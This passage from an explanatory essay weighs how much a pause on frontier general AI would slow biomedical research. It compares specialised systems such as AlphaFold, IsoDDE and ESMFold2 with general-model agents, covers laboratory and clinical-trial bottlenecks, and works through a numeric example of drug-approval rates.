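The company's main product so far is a set of models called the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. It predicts where a molecule will attach to a protein and estimates how tightly it will bind, which helps chemists decide what to make and test. In a February 2026 technical report, the company said that on structures very unlike those in its training data, IsoDDE placed the small molecule accurately about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. The gap was smaller for familiar structures. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody outside the company has replicated these results. If they hold up, specialised systems have continued to improve quickly since the Nobel Prize, at least at predicting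 how molecules bind.

But IsoDDE may not be purely specialised. In its funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) says it combines its simulation models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems, but it does not explain how it built them. If the agents rely on a general-purpose language model, AlphaFold's best-funded successor already depends on the kind of AI that a frontier limit would hold at its present level.

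Isomorphic's schedule for human trials has slipped. In January 2025 Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. A year later he expected the first trials to begin by the end of 2026. According to The Pharma Letter, several candidates had by then reached the safety and manufacturing studies that companies complete before asking the US Food and Drug Administration for permission to test a drug in people. In late November the company said only that it was in late preclinical development and "gearing up for clinical trials".

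By then Isomorphic had not given a drug to anyone. In November it reported positive preclinical results but gave no data, did not name a leading candidate and set no date for a first dose. American regulators normally have 30 days to review an application before a trial can start, so a company that had not applied by the start of December could hardly begin an American trial before the new year. A first trial would mainly test safety and dosage, and patients would wait years longer to learn whether the drug worked.

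A delay of a year or two is common in drug development and doesn't show that the science has failed. But the delay does weaken any claim that AlphaFold has already led to cures through Isomorphic, the company best placed to use it. A pause on AI didn't cause the delay, because nobody had restricted Isomorphic's models or its access to computing power.

Isomorphic may also design drugs for familiar targets. Bruce Booth, an investor at Atlas Venture, told the Wall Street Journal that companies worldwide have more than 100 programmes against each of the eight most popular drug targets, and he expects AI to increase the crowding. Better design tools could then improve on existing treatments without helping patients whose diseases have no known target. Isomorphic says it will spend some of its new money on understanding the biology of disease, where Koller's comparison suggests the need is greater.

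Advocates of an exemption have a less famous example that is much closer to reaching patients. The American company Schrödinger sells software that combines physics simulations of molecules with machine learning. Its technology helped Nimbus Therapeutics develop a psoriasis pill. The Japanese drugmaker Takeda later bought the pill, which was awaiting an FDA decision in November 2026. Ramy Farid, Schrödinger's chief executive, says people did not hear about the work "because we weren't calling it AI".

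## How specialised and general systems compare in biomedical research

Most of the proposals compared earlier would leave both AlphaFold and ChatGPT in use, although people often argue as if medicine had to choose between them. During a pause, biologists would still have existing general-purpose models, along with specialised systems that could keep improving if they stayed exempt. Without a pause, they would have similar specialised systems and stronger general models. The loss to medicine from a pause is the difference between those two situations.

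AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape far better than any chatbot, but biologists would keep AlphaFold even if new general models were paused. They would also keep any chatbot that helped in a laboratory this year. Opponents of a pause therefore have to show that the next general models would find cures that today's models, used alongside improved specialised tools, would miss or find much later.

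In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, TsviBT (2026) supposes that growth in AI capabilities tapers off, because of regulation or a technical plateau, and asks which biology tasks would still become 10 or 100 times faster. He gives designing novel experiments and understanding concepts as examples of tasks that might speed up only a little. He is mainly interested in raising adult intelligence and in technologies that let parents influence their children's genes, but both depend on the same kinds of research as cures do.

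His term "current-shape AI" covers the models people use now, as well as systems that are faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable, or that have additional training in something ordinary such as robotics simulations. It excludes significantly new designs. Millidge's selective pause would allow much of this improvement, whereas the limit on further training in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would block some of it. "Today's general models" could therefore mean quite different things under different proposals.

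Amodei expects most medical progress to follow from discoveries like CRISPR, which require the two abilities that TsviBT suspects current AI helps with least. If both are right, a pause would leave biologists with most of the time AI now saves them, but it could delay many of these discoveries.

### What general models have done

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Gemini. According to Agenda Digitale's *L'AI sta cambiando la scienza*, some agents generate ideas, and others group similar ideas together, criticise them as peer reviewers would and rank them in a tournament. The agents then revise the ideas into a research proposal for scientists to judge.

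In the best-known test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist why one family of mobile DNA turns up in many species of bacteria. His group had worked on the question for years and had not yet published its answer, which was that the DNA makes its own protein shells and takes tails from different viruses. Those tails let it enter different bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days.

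The group's experiments in bacteria had already confirmed the explanation. It is less clear how much of it was new. New Scientist pointed out that the system had received a 2023 paper by the group, which reported that this DNA takes tails from viruses. Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the group's several years is also misleading, because much of the group's time went into experiments that Co-Scientist did not do.

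Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists three biomedical areas in which researchers validated Co-Scientist's ideas. Two of these were leukaemia, where drugs it suggested slowed cancer cells in a dish, and liver scarring, where researchers tried treatments on small clumps of human liver tissue.

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also interpreted the experiments it had suggested. Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking* reports that researchers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin went through 551 papers in half an hour, then suggested looking for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye to clear waste. Researchers tested several of its candidate drugs, and two improved waste clearance in cells. After analysing the results, Robin suggested what to do next. Japanese doctors already prescribe one of its candidates,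 ripasudil, for glaucoma, so a trial could draw on existing safety data. But the study did not show that either of the two drugs preserves sight.

Biomni, a research assistant from Stanford University and its partners, covers 25 fields of biomedicine. Moran, in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*, reports that Biomni's developers started from the view that discovery is getting slower and more expensive even as papers and data multiply. Hindustan Times reports that Biomni took under an hour to analyse wearable-sensor data from 458 files, and that the researchers thought similar work would take a person about 60 hours. Biomni also planned a CRISPR cloning experiment, including the DNA pieces and laboratory steps, which scientists carried out successfully.

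If the estimate in the sensor example is right, Biomni saves about 59 hours, and a pause would preserve that saving. A future model that worked ten times as fast would save at most another 54 minutes, so Biomni already provides most of the possible gain in speed for tasks of this kind. A stronger model would matter more if it noticed something in the files that Biomni missed.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, let GPT-5 direct experiments. The model suggested recipes for making a protein in a test mixture, robots tried them, and the results went back to the model. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reaction conditions, the estimated cost per gram of protein was 40 percent below the study's benchmark. Cheaper protein helps laboratories, but the experiment did not study a disease. Researchers have long used statistical software to search for such recipes, so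 the most informative comparison would be with the same robots run by a conventional optimiser.

Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. As in the Penadés case, it is hard to tell how much the scientists had already supplied. An AI that completes an argument from unpublished findings may save its users months, but it has not shown that it could have reached the result without those findings.

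These experiments used bacteria, human cells, liver tissue and test mixtures, not patients. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) accepts that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but describes the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal". Readers can't tell from a few published successes how many of the AI scientists' suggestions failed.

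All of these systems also ran on models that would remain in use under a pause in late 2026. FutureHouse first described Robin in May 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The systems' successes therefore support Rodriguez's claim that today's general models can still do a great deal for medicine. These successes would be evidence against a pause only if later models did much better.

Evidence that newer models perform better is patchy. Stanford HAI reports that two frontier models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 17 percent on BixBench, a test of realistic biological data analysis. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. The test measures how well agents interpret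 raw data, which in everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments and ambiguous images. Better interpretation would spare scientists some wasted work, but nobody has measured how many cures would follow.

### What specialised systems have done beyond AlphaFold

Specialised systems now cover much more of biology than protein structure. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes a stretch of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements of how it functions, at single-letter resolution. This is useful because many mutations linked to disease lie outside genes, where they affect when a gene switches on rather than which protein it makes. Researchers still have to check the predictions by experiment.

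Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, can generate DNA sequences as well as interpret them. Igiogbe (2026), in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*, describes how researchers used it to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, with an existing phage as the template. The team built the most promising designs and put them into bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced phages that multiplied. Phages can treat some infections that resist antibiotics, but nobody has given these to a patient. Igiogbe notes that producing a working design is different from understanding why it works.

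Protein design has also advanced since Baker's Nobel Prize. Researchers have used RFdiffusion, a program from Baker's laboratory, to produce proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI also reports that experts saw the period covered by the scan as one of refinement rather than fundamental change.

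In May 2026 Biohub, the research organisation that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund, released a protein language model, a structure predictor called ESMFold2 and a map of 6.8 billion proteins. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) quotes Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, as saying that proteins designed with the models "function as predicted" in the laboratory. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* reports his team's claim that ESMFold2 beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins fit together, including antibodies and their targets. The team also used it to design antibodies that attach strongly to proteins involved in cancer. These are the developers' own results, but they make it hard to argue that specialised work stopped when Google broke up the AlphaFold team.

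Some specialised systems have helped researchers find drugs that worked in animals. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules they had tested for the ability to stop *E. coli* from growing. The network then identified halicin, a compound originally developed for diabetes, which cleared resistant infections in mice. The training set was small by AI standards, and the researchers did not need a general-purpose chatbot. As of 2026, halicin had not been approved as an antibiotic.

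Other drugs have reached patients. Insilico Medicine used its own specialised software to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, against it. Xu and colleagues reported a trial with 71 patients in Nature Medicine in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. The trial was small, short and mainly about safety, so a larger one could easily give a different result. But rentosertib is better evidence for specialised AI than another protein structure would be, because software helped to choose the target, the step Koller considers the main obstacle. The psoriasis pill that Schrödinger's software helped to produce is further along in development.

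On this record, specialised systems are well ahead of general ones in getting treatments to patients, partly because they started earlier. Insilico began work on its drug before capable chatbots existed, and no drug that a 2025 model first suggested could have finished development by 2026. So although the lead shows that specialised AI can produce drugs, it isn't evidence that general AI would be worse at finding them.

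Developers of biological models also don't always need as much computation as frontier models use. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion, the size of Evo 2. A protein model with 111 million parameters beat the previous leaders on a standard test. NTI finds that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks. In 2025, Vishniakov and colleagues compared seven DNA models with untrained copies of the same designs on 52 tasks. The untrained copies did as well or better on many of them.

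None of these tests involved a chatbot, so they don't settle whether specialised systems are better than general ones. But they are relevant to what biologists would lose under limits on compute. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By a standard rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per letter), its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If smaller models can do most of the same work, biologists would lose less under that limit than Evo 2's size suggests. They would still lose abilities that depend on scale, which may include writing a whole genome.

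### Tests of both kinds on the same tasks

The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI, which sells general models. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, the company says that GPT-6 models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. Researchers gave the models basic coding tools but restricted their access to specialised biology models and the internet. They compared several generations of OpenAI's models with specialised systems on a range of protein tasks.

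| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% success (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a required overall shape | 18.9% success (unreleased model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Placing a small molecule in a protein | About 93% accuracy (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole protein's shape, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.38 (unreleased model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

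The design scores come from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), which describes the result for required fragments as preliminary. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* reports the figures for small molecules and whole-protein shapes.

Software judged the designs in the first two rows by predicting what shape each protein would take, so a high score doesn't mean that the protein would work in a cell. The results also depend on which specialised systems were chosen. RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and DiffDock-L from 2024, and biologists now have stronger tools for both tasks. The general model did much worse than ESMFold2, which came out the same year. It would be fairer to compare the general model with the best current specialised system on every task.

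OpenAI also had its partner Onava make some of the proteins. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five medical targets, including PD-L1, which some cancers use to evade the immune system. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN then proposed amino-acid sequences for those shapes, and other specialised models helped to choose which candidates to make. Of 322 candidates, 35 (about 11 percent) attached to their targets. Eighteen candidates attached to one target, but just a single candidate attached to another. OpenAI acknowledges that RFdiffusion's original study reported higher rates, though the rates depend on how strictly researchers filter candidates and what they count as attachment.

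In another experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed the sequences itself. Researchers gave it the structures of known small proteins attached to their targets and hid the original sequences. Of the proteins the researchers made, 123 attached to their targets, including 14 of 107 based on three unpublished shapes. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* reports that 38 of the 123 shared only 30 to 50 percent of their sequence with the original. This makes simple copying less likely, but OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it trained the model on, so outside scientists cannot rule out that memorised sequences contributed.

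GPT-6.2 did best when it modified proteins that already worked. Of 182 redesigned antibodies, 128 still bound to their target. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI*, notes that a protein can bind to a target without changing what the target does. Researchers would also have to find out how selectively these proteins bind, how stable they are and what biological effects they have. The results are at the same early stage as most protein design, and the preprint has not passed peer review.

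UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, relaying a report in Nature, describes a separate test in which Xinming Tu of the company Phylo asked general models to predict the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Anthropic's latest Claude models did better than specialised protein language models trained on huge sets of sequences. Phylo sells a version of Biomni, so it has an interest in general models doing well. Even so, the result weakens Ricks's objection that general models are poor at biology because they learned from human language.

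Scientists quoted on the OpenAI study expect specialised systems to remain useful. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, thinks they will continue to outperform general ones on most individual tasks. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, calls the work a proof of principle and says key stages still need specialised systems.

OpenAI's comparison of its successive models is more useful for judging a pause than its comparison of those models with specialised systems. On predicting a whole protein's shape, the average score rose from 0.16 for GPT-5.6 to 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for the unreleased model. Freezing general models at any of those levels would barely affect biologists who need such predictions, because ESMFold2 already scores 0.93. On building proteins around a required fragment, however, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and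 the unreleased model scored well above it. If a pause had stopped OpenAI at GPT-6.2, biologists would have gone without that improvement unless developers of specialised systems had matched it in the meantime.

General models may offer more in flexibility than in accuracy. OpenAI says that specialised models accept only particular kinds of input, and that adding a new kind can require software changes or further training. A scientist can change a general model's task by rewriting the instruction. When OpenAI asked its models for a small protein with a chosen number of coils or strands, one unreleased model followed the instruction almost perfectly. Such flexibility could help laboratories without AI specialists to use protein design, though today's agents can already help to some extent by operating specialised tools for them.

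### Systems that combine the two

Much of the newest work combines the two kinds of system. In May 2026, Google launched Science Skills, a bundle that lets its agents use more than 30 databases and tools, including AlphaGenome and the AlphaFold database. Quartz (2026) reports Google's claim that the bundle helped researchers complete a complex analysis of a rare disease, caused by mutations in the gene AK2, in minutes rather than hours. The general model chose and combined the tools, but the biological predictions came from specialised systems.

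Scientists can still add much to a combination of general and specialised systems, as a chemistry project shows. Inc. Russia reports that Google DeepMind and the Polish start-up Molecule.one connected Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, a specialised platform that runs the start-up's robotic laboratory. The researchers let the AI choose a promising direction, and it looked for a simpler way to make carbon–carbon bonds, which drug chemists often need. It planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, but most gave poor results. Chemists found that some starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions. After 31 days the project had produced 52 compounds, 39 of them with no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The method may make drugs cheaper to develop, but nobody has yet tested it at industrial scale.

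Developers can also adapt a general model to biology. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, a large language model that OpenAI trained on common biology workflows. OpenAI wants it to help researchers cope with datasets too large for one person to absorb and a field divided into many narrow specialities. It is narrower than ChatGPT but far broader than AlphaFold, so biologists could use it at many points in a project.

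GPT-4b micro is closer to a specialised system. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes it as a miniature version of GPT-4o for protein engineering. According to an OpenAI explanation quoted in a Hacker News comment, the company started from a scaled-down GPT-4o to make use of the information it had already learned, then trained it mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and structural data. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. The redesigned proteins increased markers of that change 50-fold in cells. This is a large laboratory effect, but the markers are an early sign of reprogramming, and the result does not show that the proteins can treat a disease.

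Under a pause, Google's agents could still call a better AlphaGenome next year, even if Gemini stayed the same. OpenAI could build another GPT-4b micro from an existing general model, provided the rules allowed enough further training. Neither company could build on general models that the pause had prevented anyone from training. Because specialised and general systems can be combined, a pause would slow biomedical research less than comparing AlphaFold with a chatbot would suggest, but better general models would also improve specialised work.

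Google has shifted its emphasis from separate scientific tools toward agents. Kohli's (2026) essay on his research at Google DeepMind moves from AlphaFold and GNoME, which predicts stable materials, to open-ended agents that generate new hypotheses. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) presents Gemini for Science as part of an effort to speed up the whole scientific method, from forming hypotheses to running computational experiments. Gemini for Science includes Co-Scientist and AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better algorithms.

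The reason may be partly commercial, because Google sells Gemini and a general agent gives it a single product for all the sciences. Its agents still use AlphaFold and AlphaGenome, so the shift shows that Google wants to add general models to its specialised tools. The shift is weaker evidence that those tools are no longer worth improving.

### What specialised systems get from general AI

Specialised systems probably depend on general ones most immediately for code. Building a biological model involves preparing data, writing training software and finding errors, and general coding agents can do some of each. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that the skills that let these agents speed up language-model development would transfer easily to biological models. GovAI, which researches AI policy, is worried about dangerous models, but the agents would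 also help people build medical ones.

A pause would leave today's coding agents available, so a biology laboratory would lose only further improvements in its programming help. That keeps *p* fairly high in the calculation near the start, where *p* is the share of unrestricted work that would go ahead without newer general models. The laboratory's loss would grow with the length of the pause, and it would be larger under rules that stopped companies from running existing models or made them too expensive for universities.

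Methods from language research also pass into biology, as attention did with AlphaFold 2. The protein language models behind ESMFold2 learn partly by predicting hidden parts of a sequence, as some text models do, but with amino acids in place of words. Evo 2's design descends from research on more efficient language models. Biologists cannot predict which language research will matter to their field.

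Biological models also use the same chips as general ones. Nvidia helped to build Evo 2, which was trained on more than 2,000 of the company's H100 chips. Spending on chatbots has helped to pay for several generations of better chips, and a long pause could slow that progress. In the short run, a pause might help biologists by making chips cheaper, as Millidge expects. Whether it would help or hurt them overall depends on how quickly biology's own demand for chips is growing. GovAI estimates that the compute used to train leading biological models grows two- to fourfold a year, so cheaper chips would be useful now, but slower hardware progress would become a problem before long.

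The pattern in funding is less consistent. Stanford HAI finds that most AI models for science come from universities and government institutions, while industry dominates general-purpose models. Those institutions don't need profits from a chatbot to continue. Rives's team began at Meta, which disbanded the group in 2023 as it turned toward commercial AI. The researchers started a company, raised money from investors and later joined Biohub. Their work continued without Meta's support, but Biohub's money comes largely from the fortune Zuckerberg made from Meta.

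Commercial developers of specialised tools have trouble keeping the value they create. According to the Wall Street Journal column in Hindustan Times, much of it goes to the drugmakers that run trials and sell medicines. Schrödinger has spent decades helping drug companies design molecules but is worth less than $2 billion. This makes support from a rich parent company or a public funder more important. Isomorphic, which relies partly on Alphabet's money, is therefore more exposed to a pause than a university group funded by public grants.

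## How far laboratories and clinical trials limit both kinds of AI

Either kind of AI can propose what to make and test, but someone still has to test it. A third view is that experiments, clinical trials and delivery account for most of patients' wait for new treatments. If so, opponents of a pause exaggerate how much it would delay cures, and supporters exaggerate what specialised systems could achieve during one.

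### Invention, products and use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the broadest form of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades.

They separate three stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption happens when people and organisations decide to use them. In medicine, developing a frontier model is invention, building a drug-design program on it is innovation, and a drug company's use of that program is adoption. A limit on frontier training directly slows only invention. If the later stages determine how quickly treatments reach patients, delaying invention by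 a year would delay those treatments by less than a year.

Some of the slowness is justified caution. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-prediction program that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could flag patients doctors were already treating.

Some existing cures still don't reach many of the people who need them. Pills that can cure more than 95 percent of people with hepatitis C have been on sale since about 2014, but the World Health Organization estimates that only about one in five infected people had received them by 2022, and that the disease killed about 240,000 people that year. Better drug discovery of any kind would have saved few of those people.

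Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and they do not conclude that governments should pause AI. Someone can therefore doubt that a pause would prevent many cures and still oppose it.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in research. It says that AI agents have made hypotheses abundant and fairly cheap, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Biologists have to grow cells to test a hypothesis, whereas mathematicians can have a computer check a proof. Google DeepMind's researchers think the gap between ideas and tests is widening in most fields. The company would benefit if governments paid for more laboratories, because its agents would then be worth more, but it has no obvious reason to understate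 how much those agents help with testing.

Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a case from the journal Nature. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Google's Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one. The one it kept was to glue together the protein clusters that switch on the MYC gene, which Pertl's group had never thought of. Others had tried to dissolve the clusters.

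She and a colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting Co-Scientist, which had mistaken the clusters for the drug. Weeks later she repeated the request, adding the budget and deadlines of a doctorate, and the system returned no viable hypothesis.

In their September 2026 report *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues tried to measure how common such problems are. They work mainly at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. The report combines 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of 637 scientists. About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

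The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of that time checking AI's outputs.

Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists use general and specialised AI for mostly different tasks. They use language models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data. Both kinds produce ideas that need the same laboratories, so replacing one with the other would not clear the backlog.

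These figures have several weaknesses. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, adds that all the scientists work in the United States or Britain and that the researchers did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses. The answers are also self-reported and cover every science, not just medicine.

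According to Gamble, nearly a quarter of the scientists said that physical experiments or data collection were their constraint. The 44 percent figure for "downstream" constraints must therefore include other late stages, so the survey does not show that half of all scientists are waiting for a laboratory.

A backlog of ideas can still be useful. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments will do better by picking the best ten of a thousand ideas than by testing the only ten it has, provided someone can tell which are best. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that he expects AI to help choose by scoring ideas for feasibility, novelty and likely value. But about half of the scientists said AI was pushing their work toward safer projects, which is a bad sign if medicine depends on a few surprising discoveries.

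Nearly half of the scientists in the survey use AI every day, so adoption among researchers took years rather than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Hospitals and regulators, which are responsible for patients' safety, may still take that long.

### How much faster research could go

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain the problem. If AI makes a share *f* of a project *k* times faster, the whole project runs 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times faster. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster would shorten the project by slightly less than 5 percent.

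Laboratories and clinical trials limit AI however capable it becomes. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) starts from the premise that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task done on a computer. Mathematicians could then complete a whole project at machine speed, but most experimental scientists could not.

For *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's economists analysed about 207,000 research sessions and modelled what would happen if AI took over more of the work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that if AI did everything except physical work, on the same budget, output would rise 15 to 16 times in some computational fields. It would rise only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, because researchers in those fields spend about 40 percent of their time on physical tasks.

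Amdahl's law alone would limit the speedup in those sciences to 2.5 times (1 divided by 0.4), so the model must include some further gain, perhaps from spending the saved money on more experiments. Radar Digital says the model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses, so three to four times may be too high.

The same model can be used to estimate roughly how much research a pause could prevent. With today's AI in general use, chemistry's output would rise by a factor of 1.41. Fully automating the thinking would therefore multiply output in the laboratory sciences by a further two to three times. Missing that gain for long because of a pause would be a serious loss, although a much smaller one than talk of millions of AI geniuses suggests. The gain is also in research output, and new drugs would still have to go through trials.

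Scientists who use AI are more hopeful. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98 percent of those who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that research tasks would take less time. But reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research use of ChatGPT, and these tasks are not usually what delays a drug.

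In *A golden age of science is coming*, the blogger Noahpinion gives a stronger reason for optimism. He argues that the supply of talented people has always limited science, but that companies can create more AI researchers by building more chips and data centres. Like Amodei, he expects them to work on many problems in parallel. This would help most where a computer can check the answers. Testing a thousand AI agents' theories of Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, would take a great many mice and, eventually, patients.

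Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project in a column carried by News India Times. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost, while the factories that produced uranium and plutonium took 80 percent. He thinks intelligence might improve the success rate in cancer research but cannot avoid the years that living systems take to respond.

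Automated laboratories could remove some of the physical work. In the chemistry project that connected Gemini to a robotic laboratory, neither the chemists nor the AI noticed before the first experiments that two ingredients were incompatible, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. After they replaced one, 37 of the next 96 attempts worked.

But chemistry is unusually easy to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Robots also can't make a tumour grow faster or show any sooner whether a treatment prevents a stroke ten years later.

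### AI-developed drugs in human trials

Drugs usually go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 is meant to confirm those signs in many more patients. According to the Goldman Sachs analysis reported by fasterplease, the overall success rate of about 100 AI-developed candidates is near 10 percent, compared with 6 percent historically.

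Few AI-developed candidates have been in trials long enough to be approved, so the 10 percent is probably an estimate rather than a count of approved drugs. Analysts usually make such estimates by multiplying the success rates of the separate phases, and the Phase 3 rate for AI-developed drugs is largely guesswork. Even if all 100 candidates had finished trials and ten had succeeded, drugs with the old success rate would do at least that well by chance about one time in 13.

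Jayatunga and colleagues published a smaller, peer-reviewed count in Drug Discovery Today in 2024. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1, 21 succeeded, or 88 percent, well above the historical range of about 40 to 65 percent. Only ten had completed Phase 2, and four succeeded, or 40 percent, which is close to the industry's usual rate. With ten trials, the true rate could be from about 12 to 74 percent.

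The difference between the phases matters because companies often learn in Phase 2 that they chose the wrong target. Success in Phase 1 suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, but it is weak evidence that AI helps them choose which protein to target. Goldman Sachs reports improvement in Phase 2 as well, so the two counts differ on this more important question. Selection could also skew both counts, because a young company may start with well-understood targets, for which any drug is more likely to work.

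### A worked example

A simple example shows why the choice of targets matters so much. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, and companies start 100 projects a year, each sending one candidate into trials. If 6 percent of candidates succeed, patients get six new drugs a year, and companies test about 17 candidates for each approval. The success rate follows Goldman Sachs, and the other inputs are assumed.

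Now suppose better AI arrives at the start of year 1 and changes one thing. It might halve discovery time, cut trials from eight years to six, or raise the success rate to 10 percent by helping companies choose better targets. The change benefits only work that begins after it.

| Change | Years from start to approval | Candidates tested per approval | Extra approvals within 20 years | When they arrive |
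|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | About 17 | 0 | – |
| Discovery takes 2 years instead of 4 | 10 | About 17 | 12 | Years 11 and 12 |
| Trials take 6 years instead of 8 | 10 | About 17 | 12 | Years 7 and 8 |
| Success rises from 6 to 10 percent | 12 | 10 | 32 | 4 a year from year 13 |

Faster discovery and shorter trials each bring every later drug forward by two years. Each change produces a one-time gain of 12 approvals, after which the rate returns to six a year. Shorter trials help sooner because they also speed up drugs that companies have already discovered. A higher success rate brings no extra approvals for 12 years, but then adds four every year, and its total gain exceeds that of either other change in year 16.

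Even the 12 approvals from faster discovery depend on having enough trials. In years 3 and 4, twice as many candidates as usual would be ready for testing. If companies could not find the extra money, doctors and patients to test them, the extra candidates would wait and approvals would stay at six a year. The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' paper describe a similar problem with hypotheses they have not tested. Even instant discovery would not raise approvals unless trials expanded.

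Although Mukunda treats a better hit rate as a modest concession, it eventually matters more than speed in this example. Intelligence can't make patients respond sooner, but it could help companies run fewer trials on the wrong target.

The harm from withholding frontier models therefore depends on what the models would have improved. If they would only have sped up discovery, a two-year pause would postpone the 12 extra approvals by two years, or have no effect if trials were already full. If they would have raised the success rate to 10 percent, patients would end up eight approvals behind and stay there unless companies later revived the failed projects. If specialised systems could raise the success rate just as much during the pause, patients would lose none of those eight approvals.

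### Whether general AI can improve trials and targets

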